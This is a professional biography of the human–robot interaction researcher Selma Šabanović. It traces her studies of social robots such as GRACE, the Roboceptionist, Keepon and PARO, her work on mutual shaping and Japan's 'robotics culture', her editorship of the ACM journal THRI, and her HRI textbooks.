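# Selma Šabanović: a professional biography

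## Political science in Istanbul and a doctorate on robot makers, 1998–2007

Selma Šabanović is Professor of Informatics and Cognitive Science at Indiana University Bloomington, where she studies how people design, understand and live with robots. She also directs the university's R-House Human-Robot Interaction Lab, according to her homepage.

Her research draws on two fields. Science and technology studies (STS) examines how people make and use science and technology, and how society shapes both, often through interviews and observation. Dobrosovestnova (2023), in *Borrowing, Poking and Entangling*, recommends it to robot researchers as a corrective to two habits of thought: treating technology as the cure for social problems, and treating its effects as inevitable. Human–robot interaction (HRI) is the other field. On her *Teaching* page Šabanović gives its researchers a social task, understanding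 how people perceive robots and how robots affect them, and a technical one, designing robots that can interact with people successfully. (HRI followed by a year, as in HRI 2024, means the field's annual ACM/IEEE conference.)

Much of her own work concerns social robots, which interact with people through speech, gaze, gesture, touch or other social cues. Unlike a welding arm, which works whether or not anyone is watching, a robot receptionist fails if nobody stops to talk to it, so its designer also has to account for the people around it.

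Šabanović has studied PARO, a mechanical baby harp seal with white fur, longer than any other robot. Takanori Shibata, of Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), began the research that led to it in 1993. According to Shibata, PARO was meant to stand in for a family pet and to offer "robot therapy" in hospitals and care facilities as an alternative to therapy with live animals. After psychological tests, the developers chose an animal that most people do not know firsthand. PARO has since reached more than 30 countries, and American regulators have approved it as a medical device, according to Shibata's AIST page, *PARO, the Neurological Therapeutic Medical Robot*. HRI researchers call PARO a socially assistive robot because it is meant to help people more through interaction than through physical work.

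### From politics to robots

Šabanović earned a bachelor's degree in political science and international relations at Boğaziçi University in Istanbul in 1998. She stayed for a master's in the same subject, with a thesis on nationalism in the school textbooks of post-war Bosnia. Her CV gives the date of that degree as December 2000, while her Indiana faculty page gives 2001. She completed a doctorate in science and technology studies (STS) at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in Troy, New York, in December 2007.

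She explained the change of subject in a 2016 interview with Sophia Stuart, *When Taking Robots Global, One Size Does Not Fit All*. The first robots she saw, on a childhood trip to Japan, were huge industrial machines not designed to interact with humans. Her fascination came later, as social robotics emerged and began to converge with the social science she had trained in. She said she was intrigued by the "intersections and contradictions between robots and our social lives". On this account, robotics had also moved towards her field, because engineers who set out to build machines with social skills needed some theory of what those skills are.

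### The dissertation

Šabanović's dissertation, *Imagine All the Robots* (2007), compared social robotics laboratories in the United States and Japan. Linnda Caporael, a social psychologist, supervised it. She and Sal Restivo, another member of the examining committee, had already written about social robots. The US National Science Foundation paid for part of the research with a dissertation improvement grant. The same grant later supported Šabanović (2010), a paper on "mutual shaping", the view that society and technology influence each other.

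The dissertation starts from the premise that roboticists build machines and also produce stories about human behaviour. Šabanović asked how robot designs express a culture's ideas about social interaction and thought, sometimes without the designers noticing. She also asked how laboratories handle social questions alongside technical ones, and how their work changes the boundaries between social science, natural science and engineering.

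In the interview with Stuart, for example, Šabanović discussed how people in Japanese robotics often trace their field to the mechanical puppets of the Edo period (1600–1867) and to a belief that objects can be alive. She was interested in how roboticists turned this origin story into particular designs and uses, and did not offer it as the explanation of why Japan builds social robots. She was also interested in how local ideas about the right way to present oneself or show emotion ended up in a robot's behaviour.

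To find out, she interviewed researchers in both countries and attended their conferences. In 2005 she was a visiting scholar at two of their institutions. At AIST in Tsukuba she worked in Shibata's laboratory, which led to a joint paper on how people in seven countries judged PARO. Šabanović (2014), a later paper, also deals with Japanese roboticists, including PARO's makers, and examines how they invoke culture to ground their work. At Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute in Pittsburgh she worked with Marek Michalowski and Reid Simmons, and most of her early publications on robots came out of that collaboration.

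An ethnographer in a laboratory usually observes, asks questions and writes up the results for other social scientists. In both places, Šabanović also took part in designing and testing the robots, and she used her position on the team to question what its members took for granted. She called this "critical practice" in her dissertation and "critical participation" on her later *Projects* page.

Šabanović, Michalowski and Caporael (2007), in *Making friends*, described what it involved from day to day. The team argued, for instance, over whether to call the people in its videos "users", "participants", "subjects", "interaction partners" or even "resources" for the robot. The choice mattered because "user" implies that the designer has already decided what the person can do, while "resource" puts the robot at the centre and takes away the person's agency.

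Another disagreement was about a touch-screen on which strangers would give a robot directions. A roboticist wanted them to enter a whole sequence of instructions, as if writing a program. A designer proposed a few arrows instead, pointing out that entering a sequence would put people off and that the project aimed to observe as many encounters as possible.

The hardest disagreement to settle was about evidence. Šabanović and colleagues reported that roboticists commonly dismissed ethnographic findings as "anecdotal" and preferred things they could count. So the team filmed people with robots, labelled the behaviour frame by frame and counted it, which put observations about social context into a form that engineers would accept.

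### Robots in the Wild

The fullest example of the method is *Robots in the Wild* (2006), a paper that Šabanović presented with her Carnegie Mellon colleagues Michalowski and Simmons at an engineering workshop in Istanbul. The three researchers objected to the usual practice of testing social robots in the laboratories that built them. Builders share the assumptions behind the design, so their tests tend to confirm them. Builders also help the robot with words and gestures, often without noticing how much they are helping. The researchers called this help "scaffolding" and wanted to see what happened without it.

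They filmed two robots, each a wheeled base with an animated face on a flat screen. GRACE roamed an artificial intelligence conference in Pittsburgh in 2005, asking attendees to point the way to a team member in a pink hat. The Roboceptionist had stood in a booth at the entrance to a Carnegie Mellon building since 2003. Visitors typed questions to it about offices or the weather, and it told stories intended to bring them back.

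A handheld camera followed GRACE for 3.6 hours over three days, and two security cameras recorded the Roboceptionist for 12.5 hours over two days. The researchers used behavioural analysis software to label each utterance, movement, gesture and glance by the robots, the people interacting with them and passers-by. They aligned the Roboceptionist labels with the robot's log to compare what its software had registered with what a human observer saw. They also ran a lag-sequential analysis, which counts how often one event follows another within a set time. The window for GRACE was five seconds, during which a person it approached would either respond or turn away.

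GRACE obtained help in 86% of 391 interactions, which would count as a success if the test measured only task completion. But the video also showed that people's responses depended heavily on the occasion. At a reception and a banquet, people were more likely than not to respond to GRACE's approach by turning to it, looking at it or touching its screen. In the hallway between talks, they were as likely to disengage as to engage. The banquet took place in that same hallway, so the floor plan cannot fully explain the difference. People's purpose in being there seems to have mattered more.

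The Roboceptionist did worse because its software estimated people's interest mainly from where they stood. Its log recorded 1,500 people as engaged and 772 as interacting, while the human coders counted 178 and 195. Even standing directly in front of the booth was a poor sign of interest, since the person did not interact in 32% of 184 such cases.

The robot was also slow to react, and often greeted people who had already walked past. It turned its screen towards people nearby 816 times, but only a fifth of these turns came within a second of the person's passing, when someone walking at an average pace could still see the screen. About half took three seconds or more. The researchers concluded that the robot needed to anticipate movement and not just react to it.

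Both robots were also designed for one user at a time. Several people took part in 53% of GRACE's 171 touch-screen interactions, taking turns or explaining the task to each other, and in 46% of the Roboceptionist's 120 interactions. Parents typed for children they had placed in front of the robot, and friends swapped places at the keyboard, which confused a system built to recognise a single partner. These problems would not have come up in a laboratory session with one recruited participant and an engineer standing by.

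The evidence was limited. There were only 31 minutes of film from the reception, the single event where people were keenest on GRACE, and the Roboceptionist footage had no sound. People at an artificial intelligence conference are also unlikely to represent the general public. The researchers did not keep the distance from the robots that they recommended to others. Michalowski and Simmons had helped to develop both machines, and Šabanović had co-written the technical report on GRACE's search for the hat. Their involvement is less of a concern for the comparison between the Roboceptionist's log and the video, which is also the finding most damaging to the design.

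The argument for studying robots outside the laboratory has since become common in HRI. *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (2024) describes much of the field's earlier work as controlled laboratory experiments and notes that HRI 2024 took "HRI in the real world" as its theme. But *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public* (2026), which cites the 2006 study, found that researchers still had no single place to share what they learn from such deployments.

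### A dancing robot and a questionnaire about a seal

The Roboceptionist's bad timing contributed to a broader interest in rhythm, since people who get on well tend to coordinate their movements. Michalowski, Šabanović and Kozima (2007) tested the idea in *A dancing robot for rhythmic social interaction* with Keepon, a yellow rubber robot 12 centimetres tall that looks like a snowman. Hideki Kozima had designed it in 2003 to communicate with children.

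Michalowski's thesis, *Rhythmic human robot social interaction* (2010), gives the full account. At a Japanese research institute's open house in July 2006, the robot Keepon bobbed on a table while children's songs played and a sign invited visitors to dance. Keepon took its tempo from a camera pointed at the children, though it looked as if it was following the music. The camera tracked the children poorly, so Keepon drifted in and out of time with the songs, which by accident let the researchers compare how children responded in each case. Of 116 children whose behaviour one coder labelled, 35 danced, and significantly more of them began when Keepon happened to be in time with the music as they arrived (p = 0.0023).

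That difference was probably not due to chance, but the influence of other children might explain it. Keepon took its tempo from whoever had been moving in front of it, so it may have been in time more often when children were already dancing well, and a newcomer might have been copying those children. The researchers did not code how the children influenced each other. A more controlled study followed at a child-study laboratory in February 2007, without Šabanović, but the three-year-olds were too uncomfortable to dance as the researchers had hoped. The laboratory setting may have been the reason, though Michalowski thought the children's age and the strangeness of the robot could also have been factors.

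The PARO survey covered far more people in much less detail. Shibata and Šabanović (2008), with Kazuyoshi Wada and Yousuke Ikeda, compared questionnaires from exhibitions in Japan, the United Kingdom, Sweden, Italy, South Korea, Brunei and the United States. Shibata had already studied the first six countries, but the American forms, from a New York technology fair in 2006, were new. Visitors watched a demonstration, stroked or held the seal, and then rated it on 13 five-point items such as "Cute", "Relaxing" and "I want it for myself". Of the 1,854 forms returned, 1,419 had complete answers to those items.

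Ratings of PARO were high in every country, and higher among women and people who liked animals. The researchers then used principal component analysis to reduce the many related answers to two underlying dimensions. The three European countries scored higher on the first, a comfortable feeling like that of being with a real animal. Japan and South Korea scored higher on the second, a favourable impression that encourages interaction. Brunei and the United States scored high on both. Shibata and Šabanović suggested that Europeans might respond more readily to PARO as therapy, and people in Japan and South Korea might accept it more as a pet for fun.

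A few minutes at an exhibition stand is limited evidence for such broad conclusions. The respondents had chosen to attend and to fill in a form. The venues ranged from a science museum in London to a trade fair in Brunei, over six years, so differences between countries could partly reflect differences between events. The American result is based on 70 complete forms.

The survey also could not show how people would treat the seal after the first encounter. In 2006, when PARO was already on sale in Japan, Šabanović and colleagues had pointed out that nobody knew how people would interact with it at home without help from roboticists and nursing staff. Finding out would require observing PARO in use for longer, which Šabanović began to do in a nursing home after she moved to Indiana.

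## Stanford, the move to Indiana and the first R-House studies, 2008–2016

Šabanović taught at Rensselaer as an adjunct in 2008, shortly after finishing her doctorate there. Her *Bio* page lists her as a lecturer in Stanford University's Program in Science, Technology and Society from 2008 to 2009. In fall 2009 Šabanović, who had trained in the social study of robotics, became an assistant professor at Indiana University's School of Informatics and Computing.

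At Indiana she founded R-House, originally a "Living Lab" for research on everyday human–robot interaction. Its members built prototypes, asked people to evaluate them and tried them out in the places where they might be used. Šabanović writes on her *Projects* page that they did this early because robots are expensive to develop, people's ideas of what a robot can be often come from stereotypes, and little is known about what will affect a robot in daily use. The lab therefore kept its prototypes simple and built them from easily obtained parts, so that it could change them and others could copy them. The prototypes included a robot for managing breaks and a minimalist robotic face.

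She also taught a course on HRI for senior undergraduates and graduate students, and won teaching and junior faculty awards between 2011 and 2016. With colleagues at Indiana's School of Education and the University of Alaska Fairbanks, she developed a robotics curriculum for grades 6 to 12 in which students chose their own design problems. She spent the summer of 2014 as a visiting professor at Bielefeld University's centre for cognitive interaction technology in Germany, and became an associate professor at Indiana in summer 2016.

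### Mutual shaping as a way to design robots

Her main theoretical paper of these years, *Robots in society, society in robots* (Šabanović, 2010), came out of her doctoral fieldwork. It drew on interviews with 40 robotics researchers in Japan and the United States, and on speeches, exhibitions and books for the public. She argued that the field mostly took a "technologically determinist" view, in which technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to the result, and that roboticists who talked about "social impact" and "acceptance" already treated society as passive.

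In one of Šabanović's examples, a researcher at Osaka University told her that people in cities now find it hard to ask strangers for directions, and proposed humanoid robots at train stations as a more natural source of information than a small screen. Another researcher worried that Japan's ageing towns would feel deserted and suggested that androids could supply "human presence" in exchanges of one to five minutes. Both researchers began with a social problem, spent little time on its causes and defined it in a way that suited the available machine. For example, an android can provide presence if presence is defined as a humanlike body and a few minutes of conversation.

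Companies interested in home robots had a similar difficulty with the market. One interviewee said they "have the technologies, just not applications". They were looking for a use that would persuade people to accept what engineers had already built. Šabanović saw this as another attempt to solve a social problem by technical means.

Her alternative was mutual shaping, which she illustrated with studies of the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. The Roomba led to changes that an engineer could not have predicted from its specifications. In some households, men and teenagers who had not helped with the cleaning began to do so once it arrived. Some owners, in turn, named the machine and treated it more like a pet than an appliance.

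Šabanović acknowledged that mutual shaping offers no direct guidance on how to design a robot. She inferred from it that designers should ask throughout the process what their technical choices mean for different groups of people, and she reviewed several ways of doing so. Testing a robot in a public place, as she had done with GRACE, can expose bad assumptions, but by then the team has already spent its money on hardware and software. Researchers can also study a setting before they build anything for it, as one team had done in older people's homes.

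She and her colleagues alternated the two steps in what they called "outside-in design". For a robot that performed shadow puppetry, they first analysed how people interacted when performing it together, then built models of that behaviour into the robot and surveyed the people who performed with it. Participatory design (co-design) goes further by making future users designers too. Her example was a project in which residents used robotics to investigate their neighbourhood.

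Šabanović's criticism of the field is persuasive in individual cases, but it is hard to tell how widely it applies. She did not report how many of the 40 interviewees held the determinist view, and some of the boldest statements she quoted came from other sources, including a Honda presenter and a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Some roboticists wanted to hear more from the public, and one said that applied research should follow the requests of society and the user. She also did not cite a comparison in which a robot designed with its users did better than one designed without them. Her case for participation at this stage was partly practical, about avoiding robots that do not fit their setting, and partly political, about who should have a say.

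Critical work on robots continued to cite the paper for years. In their *Introduction* to a special issue on critical robotics research, Serholt, Ljungblad and Ní Bhroin (2021) cited it when they observed that people treat robots as engineering problems while designing them to solve societal ones. Šabanović returned to the idea in a later book chapter, *Designing Social Embeddedness*, which offered HRI researchers eight approaches for putting it into practice.

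### The argument about robot nannies

Mutual shaping also matters for robot ethics, because it implies that ethical choices begin well before a product goes on sale. Šabanović addressed this in *It takes a village to construct a robot* (2010), a commentary on *The crying shame of robot nannies* (2010) by Noel and Amanda Sharkey of the University of Sheffield. The Sharkeys had asked what might happen if robots replaced a child's main carers for part or all of the time. The journal had invited replies of up to 2,000 words from any discipline in a call posted on the blog Moral Machines (2009).

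The Sharkeys argued that robots could not respond to a baby with the subtlety that healthy attachment requires. They thought a child raised mostly by a robot would probably show signs of neglect and might develop an attachment disorder. They deliberately chose the case of near-exclusive care. Engineers often push a system until it breaks, then work backwards to find where the problem began, and the Sharkeys wanted to do the same with childcare, where nobody could run the experiment.

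Šabanović considered the ethics of robot design in its social setting. She discussed the "meso level", a social science term for the families, organisations and communities between an individual and society as a whole. She also discussed the "social ecology" of robots, meaning the people and practices around the machine. On this view, studying only a child and a robot alone in a room is too narrow, because other people decide what the robot is for and how long it stays switched on.

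Sharkey and Sharkey (2010) replied to all the commentators together in *Robot nannies get a wheel in the door*. They conceded that they had not considered the meso level. But they pointed out that research on a robot's social ecology might help the public understand the robot's limits without stopping anyone from using it at home for exclusive childcare. This objection is fair, because companies can sell robots without consulting such research.

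Elsewhere in the same reply, however, the Sharkeys came closer to her kind of analysis. Another commentator, Blay Whitby, had suggested that parents would start with good intentions but leave the child with the robot for longer as pressure at work increased. The Sharkeys accepted that robots were more likely to enter the home this way than through false advertising. If so, working hours matter to the outcome as much as the robot's abilities, and only a study of families and employers would reveal their effect.

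### Does Japan love robots?

Šabanović returned to the Japanese half of her doctoral comparison in *Inventing Japan's 'robotics culture'* (2014), an article in the journal *Social Studies of Science*. She cited surveys across countries that cast doubt on any unique Japanese enthusiasm for robots. Popular writers often attribute this enthusiasm to Shinto, the country's indigenous religion, which allows for spirits in objects, or to a childhood spent with friendly robots in comics. She also cited historical work showing that popular images in 1930s Japan depicted robots as threatening machines from abroad. The mechanical dolls now presented as the robots' ancestors had fallen into relative obscurity until the 1960s, when they became useful as evidence that Japan's technology was not all imported.

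Šabanović herself asked how roboticists use the idea of Japanese culture. Besides spending months at AIST in 2005, she had interviewed 25 researchers at 16 laboratories, and in June 2012 she toured sites connected with PARO for two weeks. She called what she found "repeated assembly," in which people combine older customs and beliefs with new technology, and both change in the process.

Her first case was PARO, which Shibata presented to her as a continuation of the craft traditions of his home town, Nanto City. The factory stands on the site of an old silk plant, where two workers assemble each seal by hand from more than 200 parts. Every PARO comes with a birth certificate that lists Nanto as its birthplace but doesn't mention Tsukuba, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology or the University of Zurich, where Shibata had also worked during PARO's development. Shibata compared buying a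 PARO to buying a local wood carving, which people pay a lot for because they can see the skill in it. In Japan about 60% of PAROs had gone to private buyers, while buyers abroad were mostly institutions.

HRP-2, a humanoid robot at AIST, performed a folk dance, and its makers said that such robots could preserve dances that no one was left to perform. Their more pressing reasons were commercial. After building the robot in two years, they had spent six looking for a commercial use without success, but a group of country hotels had offered to buy it as a dancer.

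Both culture and engineering shaped the robot's appearance. The team considered modelling it on Astroboy, the hero of a popular comic, but Astroboy's slim, round body had no room for the parts. They also feared that people would object to putting a robot that looked like a boy to work. They turned instead to an artist known for *Patlabor*, a series about robots that do industrial and municipal jobs. Dancing was still too fast for the hardware, and the robot sometimes fell over.

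In her third case, researchers at Waseda University were trying to give robots *kansei*, roughly feeling or sensibility. They said it comes from the *kokoro*, a word that covers heart, mind and spirit. For a violin-playing robot, they first measured a human player's force and speed, but found that these did not capture what it means to play with feeling. They made progress once they added listeners' opinions of the performance. The researchers described this approach as distinctively Japanese and contrasted it with a Western emphasis on reason. Šabanović noted that they left out American and European work on emotional robots, such as Kismet, which Cynthia Breazeal had built to display emotion and use it to guide its own behaviour.

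She credited the roboticists with admitting that technology is shaped by where it is made, which scientists elsewhere often avoid doing. But she objected that they treated Japanese culture as fixed and shared by everyone. One interviewee said robots appealed partly because foreign workers make people in Japan nervous. In that argument, robots that fit local customs become a way to avoid immigration, and the appeal to tradition makes a political choice look natural.

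Šabanović acknowledged that the researchers might have talked about culture because a foreign visitor, interviewing them in English for a comparative study, expected it. She answered that she had not specifically asked about culture, that the roboticists had generally brought it up themselves, and that the same themes appeared in publications and in daily laboratory life. A more serious limit seems to be that Shibata was her host and collaborator as well as her subject, and that he guided the tour on which much of the PARO case depends. The article is strong evidence of how these engineers explained their work, but it does not show what most people in Japan think of robots. Šabanović noted that few people had yet had the chance to live with one.

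### PARO in a nursing home

At Indiana, Šabanović worked on PARO, a robotic seal, with Wan-Ling Chang, Casey Bennett and Lesa Huber. Their paper *PARO robot affects diverse interaction modalities in group sensory therapy for older adults with dementia* (2013) reports on ten residents with varying degrees of dementia at a local nursing home. A therapist led seven weekly group sessions with PARO. The researchers recorded how much the residents looked, spoke and touched, distinguishing the person interacting directly with the robot from the others in the group.

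Residents became more active with PARO, whether they interacted with it directly or only sat nearby, although the kind of activity differed between the two roles. The effect grew steadily over the seven weeks. The researchers took this as a sign that novelty, which normally wears off, was not the only cause. Residents also interacted with the seal in quite different ways.

This was much closer to ordinary use than the exhibition questionnaires had been, but ten people in one home cannot show how residents in general would respond. The therapist was also part of every session, and both she and the group may have become better at using PARO over the weeks. An increase in activity does not necessarily mean better health. The study supports only the claim that a seal robot can be a useful tool for a therapist.

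In *Interaction Expands Function* (2015), Chang and Šabanović studied PARO without therapist-led sessions. For three months, they left the robot in a public area of a nursing home, where residents, staff and visitors could approach it as they liked, and analysed their observations qualitatively. How people used the robot depended on their gender, on whether someone else introduced or explained it, and on what they decided it was. Staff members' views of robots in elder care also changed after they spent time around it.

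The title resembles a remark Shibata made in New York in 2007, that "interaction will enlarge the number of functions" of PARO, which he meant as a design principle. The nursing-home study shows a drawback of this principle, since a robot whose usefulness depends on the people around it may do little for a resident whom nobody helps to start using it. This evidence also comes from a small setting, where people chose for themselves whether to approach the robot. *Integrative Social Robotics Hands-On* cites the 2013 work on PARO among the ethnographic studies that developers can use to learn about the places where their robots will be used.

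### Groups, co-design and the history of the field

The GRACE footage had shown that people often approach a robot together. At Indiana, Šabanović also worked with Marlena Fraune, Steven Sherrin and the social psychologist Eliot Smith to study how people respond to several robots at once. Psychologists had long known that people respond differently to human groups than to individuals. *Rabble of Robots Effects* (2015) tested whether the same was true of robots.

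Each participant watched a video of either one robot or a group of robots, which resembled humans, animals or plain machines. Each saw only one of these six combinations, then answered questions about their attitudes to robots in general, their emotions and the traits they associated with robots. Groups produced more positive responses than single robots for some types and more negative responses for others.

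The researchers called the experiment exploratory. Participants watched a video, so a robot could not crowd or ignore them as it might in a corridor. In 2016 the US National Science Foundation awarded $499,115 for further research on groups. The *Selma Sabanovic* page in dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists later experiments, including one from 2019 on whether people compete more with robots in groups than one to one.

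Co-design let Šabanović act on what she had recommended in 2010. With Chang, Bennett, Jennifer Piatt and David Hakken, she invited therapists and older adults with depression to help develop ideas for socially assistive robots for home use. *A robot of my own*, an early account of the project, appeared in 2015. Unlike PARO's users, the participants were involved before there was a finished robot. The project produced design ideas but did not test whether a robot relieves depression. Šabanović, Piatt and Bennett continued this work with other colleagues, publishing guidelines in 2024 for a robot modelled on emotional support animals, according to dblp.

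She also continued to study roboticists. With Staša Milojević, a colleague at Indiana, and Peter Asaro, she recorded oral histories of pioneers in the field for a project called *Robotics History: Narratives and Networks*. The IEEE Robotics and Automation Society funded it. The three researchers planned a public, interactive online archive and a book. Šabanović and Milojević also mapped co-authorship and citations to compare the pioneers' recollections with the publication record.

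## Journal editor, conference organiser and textbook author, 2010–2024

While Šabanović was recording the memories of robotics pioneers, she was also helping to run the conference of a much younger field, human-robot interaction (HRI). The conference began in 2006, and she was its workshops co-chair in 2010, a few months after she arrived at Indiana. She was later its registration chair and publication chair. Such posts involve a lot of administration and little say over the research, but her next two gave her more influence over what the field discussed.

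Šabanović and the computer scientist Ana Paiva were program co-chairs of HRI 2016 in Christchurch, New Zealand, and ran the selection of papers. *HRI'16 chairs' welcome* (Bartneck, Nagai and colleagues, 2016), which both also signed, described the conference as "highly selective" and "single track". Single track means that only one session runs at a time, so everyone can hear every talk, but there is room for relatively few. The people who choose the papers therefore have considerable influence over what researchers from other disciplines hear.

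The organisers chose "Natural Interaction" as the year's theme and invited papers in four categories: studies, technical advancements, design, and theory and method. Each category had its own chair. This was sensible because submissions to the field range from algorithms to accounts of life in a nursing home, and reviewers cannot judge both by the same standard. Šabanović had met roboticists' distrust of ethnography during her doctoral research. Separate categories made it easier to send a paper to someone who understood its methods, though they could not remove that prejudice.

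The opening session, listed in dblp's *11th HRI 2016*, was on robots that assist people. Its first paper described a participatory design project on how robots could guide blind people in large buildings. The next dealt with health care delivered through a robot and what difference it makes if patients can see the operator.

Two years later Šabanović and the Japanese roboticist Takayuki Kanda were general co-chairs of HRI 2018, which met in Chicago from 5 to 8 March. They edited the proceedings with Guy Hoffman and Adriana Tapus, according to dblp's *13th HRI 2018*. In the three keynotes, Kerstin Dautenhahn spoke about useful roles for social robots in society, Steve Cousins about the difficulties of building a service robotics business, and David Mindell, a historian of technology and an engineer, about autonomy in human environments. Šabanović has since put a book by Mindell on the reading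 list for her undergraduate course on robots in society.

In 2024 she was general co-chair of the IEEE International Conference on Robot and Human Interactive Communication (RO-MAN), the other long-running annual conference on robots and people.

### The journal and its move to ACM

The HRI conference had no associated journal for its first six years. Sara Kiesler of Carnegie Mellon University and Michael Goodrich of Brigham Young University founded the *Journal of Human-Robot Interaction* in 2012, with the support of the conference's steering committee. The first issue, published that July, was a special issue on work combining the engineering of systems with the human sciences.

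One of its articles modelled the timing of turn-taking between a person and a robot, and another examined why robots for people with autism had had so little influence on clinical research. In a third, children in a classroom learned vocabulary by teaching it to a robot. Laurel Riek reviewed 54 "Wizard of Oz" experiments, in which a hidden person controls some or all of what the robot does, and proposed guidelines for reporting them. Readers need to know what the hidden operator did to tell how much of a result is due to the robot.

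Šabanović became co-editor-in-chief with Odest Chadwicke Jenkins, a roboticist at the University of Michigan. Her 2017 CV dates the post to 2016, when the journal still had its old name, but the biography for her later keynote at the Inter.HAI workshop gives 2017. The CV is probably more reliable because it is closer to the event, and the later date may reflect the announcement of the journal's new title.

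In July 2017, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2017) announced that it would take over the journal in January 2018 and rename it *ACM Transactions on Human-Robot Interaction* (THRI). ACM is a large professional society for computing and already co-sponsored the HRI conference. It offered the journal a more secure future and a place in its Digital Library, which millions of computing professionals can use. Scott Delman, ACM's director of publications, wanted closer ties with researchers in robotics and artificial intelligence. He also promised that the journal would remain open access (free to read), though ACM would look at new ways of providing this.

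Jenkins and Šabanović aimed to keep HRI growing as a field of study, in quality as well as quantity. They also aimed to get timely and productive feedback from readers and to cultivate new ideas in both robotics and the human-centred sciences.

The journal already had sections for computational, social and behavioural, and design research. The editors planned to recruit more colleagues to the editorial team and add a section on mechanical HRI, covering areas such as haptics (touch) and mechatronics (combined mechanical and electronic engineering). They thought that good research in these areas lacked a route into HRI. Šabanović, who had spent years arguing that engineers should take social research seriously, also wanted to bring more engineering into the journal.

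In the same announcement, she said HRI had grown in little more than a decade from "a small set of loosely-connected researchers and groups" into a thriving community. She expected the journal to be a "catalyst" for further work.

The number of articles rose, but not straight away. Beebe (2024), a bibliography of the journal by Nelson Beebe of the University of Utah, lists 17 items for 2017, 23 for 2018, 24 for 2019 and 28 for 2020. The old journal had published 29 in 2013. The larger increase came afterwards, with 41 items in 2021, 48 in 2022 and 55 in 2023. The journal had also gone from two or three issues a year to four.

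It is hard to say how much of this growth was due to the editors or ACM. The field was growing anyway, as Šabanović had pointed out, and the sharpest rise began three years after the move. The totals also cover only what the journal published, so they don't show whether it grew because more people submitted work or because it accepted a larger share of submissions, which would have different implications for its quality. Šabanović and Jenkins assessed the journal themselves in a three-page editorial, *ACM Transactions on Human-Robot Interaction: The State of the Journal* (2022).

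Christoph Bartneck, one of the chairs of HRI 2016, interviewed Šabanović and two other journal editors for an HRI Podcast episode on journal publishing. Agnieszka Wykowska represented the *International Journal of Social Robotics* and Bilge Mutlu the HRI section of *Frontiers in Robotics and AI*. They discussed open access and the future of scientific publishing.

### What the journal published

The August 2019 issue shows how broadly the editors defined the field. In *Editorial*, Šabanović and Jenkins (2019) introduced five articles. The first applied legal ideas of consent to ordinary encounters with robots, such as a robot waiter approaching someone or a household robot moving a person's belongings to help. People rarely agree to such things explicitly, so the question is what a robot may reasonably assume they consent to.

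Two articles were about robot learning. In one, a robot shopkeeper learned first from existing data and then from its own encounters with customers, driven by a form of programmed curiosity, so that it could adapt to individuals. The editors reported that this could improve the customers' experience. The other article classified the ways two people work together at close quarters and used the results to train robots by imitation.

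The remaining two papers dealt with how robots combine different kinds of signals. One presented a framework for studying interaction on timescales from a few milliseconds to decades. The other reported online and field tests of a museum guide robot that did not look human. People's experience could be better when the designers based its behaviour on the robot's own strengths than when they copied human guides. This finding challenges the common assumption in social robotics that a robot should behave as much like a person as possible.

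By the September 2023 issue there were 13 articles, several of them about the field's own research practices. Katie Winkle and colleagues reviewed the gender balance of participants in 15 years of research. Mariah Schrum and colleagues examined how HRI researchers use Likert scales, the graded ratings common in questionnaires, and found "concerning trends". This criticism is relevant to much of the field because studies often depend on such ratings, as Shibata and Šabanović's survey of PARO did.

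Damien Rudaz and colleagues studied the first moments a participant and a robot spend in the same room. Researchers often leave these moments out of their recordings and written methods, although they can affect whether the person greets the robot at all. Šabanović and her colleagues had described a similar problem in 2006, when help from a robot's builders went unnoticed.

Editors depend on what authors send and what reviewers recommend, so she should not be credited with these articles. The mechanical section is also difficult to judge from a single issue. The September 2023 issue includes one article on how people react to robot hands and another on controlling a robot remotely, but most of it concerns how people perceive, trust or work with robots.

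Šabanović's editorship ended between July 2023 and June 2024, after about seven years. When James Young, of the University of Manitoba, announced the same issue on 14 July 2023, he was managing editor, and Jenkins and Šabanović were still named as editors-in-chief (Young, 2023, in *New Issue*). By the time the June 2024 issue came out, Young and Iolanda Leite, of the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, had taken over and signed as editors-in-chief (Leite and Young, 2024, in *New Issue*).

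### Textbooks for a field without one

For a long time, those who taught HRI had to put their courses together themselves. In *HRI Education Workshop*, Berry, Bethel and Šabanović (2015) observed that the field had no standardised textbook or curriculum, and invited teachers to compare how they put their courses together. They were mainly interested in university courses, but also welcomed people who taught in schools or outside formal education.

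The same three researchers later edited a special issue of the journal on the subject. In their *Introduction to the Special Issue on HRI Education* (2017), they reported that the subject was becoming popular at every level from elementary school to graduate programmes. There were several excellent review articles but still no textbook. Review articles are written for people who can already read research in the area, so they are little help to psychology students new to robot hardware or engineering students who have never designed a questionnaire.

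Šabanović and colleagues thought the mix of disciplines was both good for students and hard on them. They called for more discussion of different approaches to teaching HRI and of the standards a curriculum might need. These two aims are in some tension, because a shared standard makes it easier to know what a graduate has learned but could also settle too early which disciplines count as central.

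Šabanović's own HRI course, which she has taught in most fall semesters since 2010, is an example of what teachers had to cover. The readings come from robotics, psychology, human–computer interaction, cognitive science, design and ethics. In the laboratory sessions, students use Arduino, an inexpensive programmable circuit board. They design, build and evaluate their own prototype, which counts for half the grade. Šabanović had taught the course for about ten years before she could assign her own textbook.

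Šabanović wrote *Human-Robot Interaction: An Introduction* (Cambridge University Press, 2020) with Bartneck, Tony Belpaeme, Friederike Eyssel, Kanda and Merel Keijsers. She had served as a conference chair with Bartneck in Christchurch and with Kanda in Chicago. Eyssel, a social psychologist, is at Bielefeld University, where Šabanović had spent the summer of 2014. The authors' training ranges from computer science and robotics to psychology and, in Šabanović's case, STS.

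The book requires no particular background. It explains how robots work and how to design them, then how people and robots communicate, including through distance, gesture, speech and emotion. Other chapters cover research methods, applications and the place of robots in society. For the second edition, in 2024, the authors added exercises and a chapter on how people perceive robots, and updated the material on hardware, software and artificial intelligence.

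Her other book of 2024, *Designing Interactions with Robots: Methods and Perspectives*, is a collection she edited with Maria Luce Lupetti, Cristina Zaga, Nazli Cila and Malte Jung. CRC Press published it open access.

The editors wanted to fill a narrower gap than the textbook had. By then, newcomers to HRI could find guidance on engineering a robot or running an experiment with one, but designers' knowledge was harder to find because they learned much of it by working alongside other designers and seldom wrote it down. The contributors therefore described methods, tools and techniques for different stages of a project, for readers with no design training.

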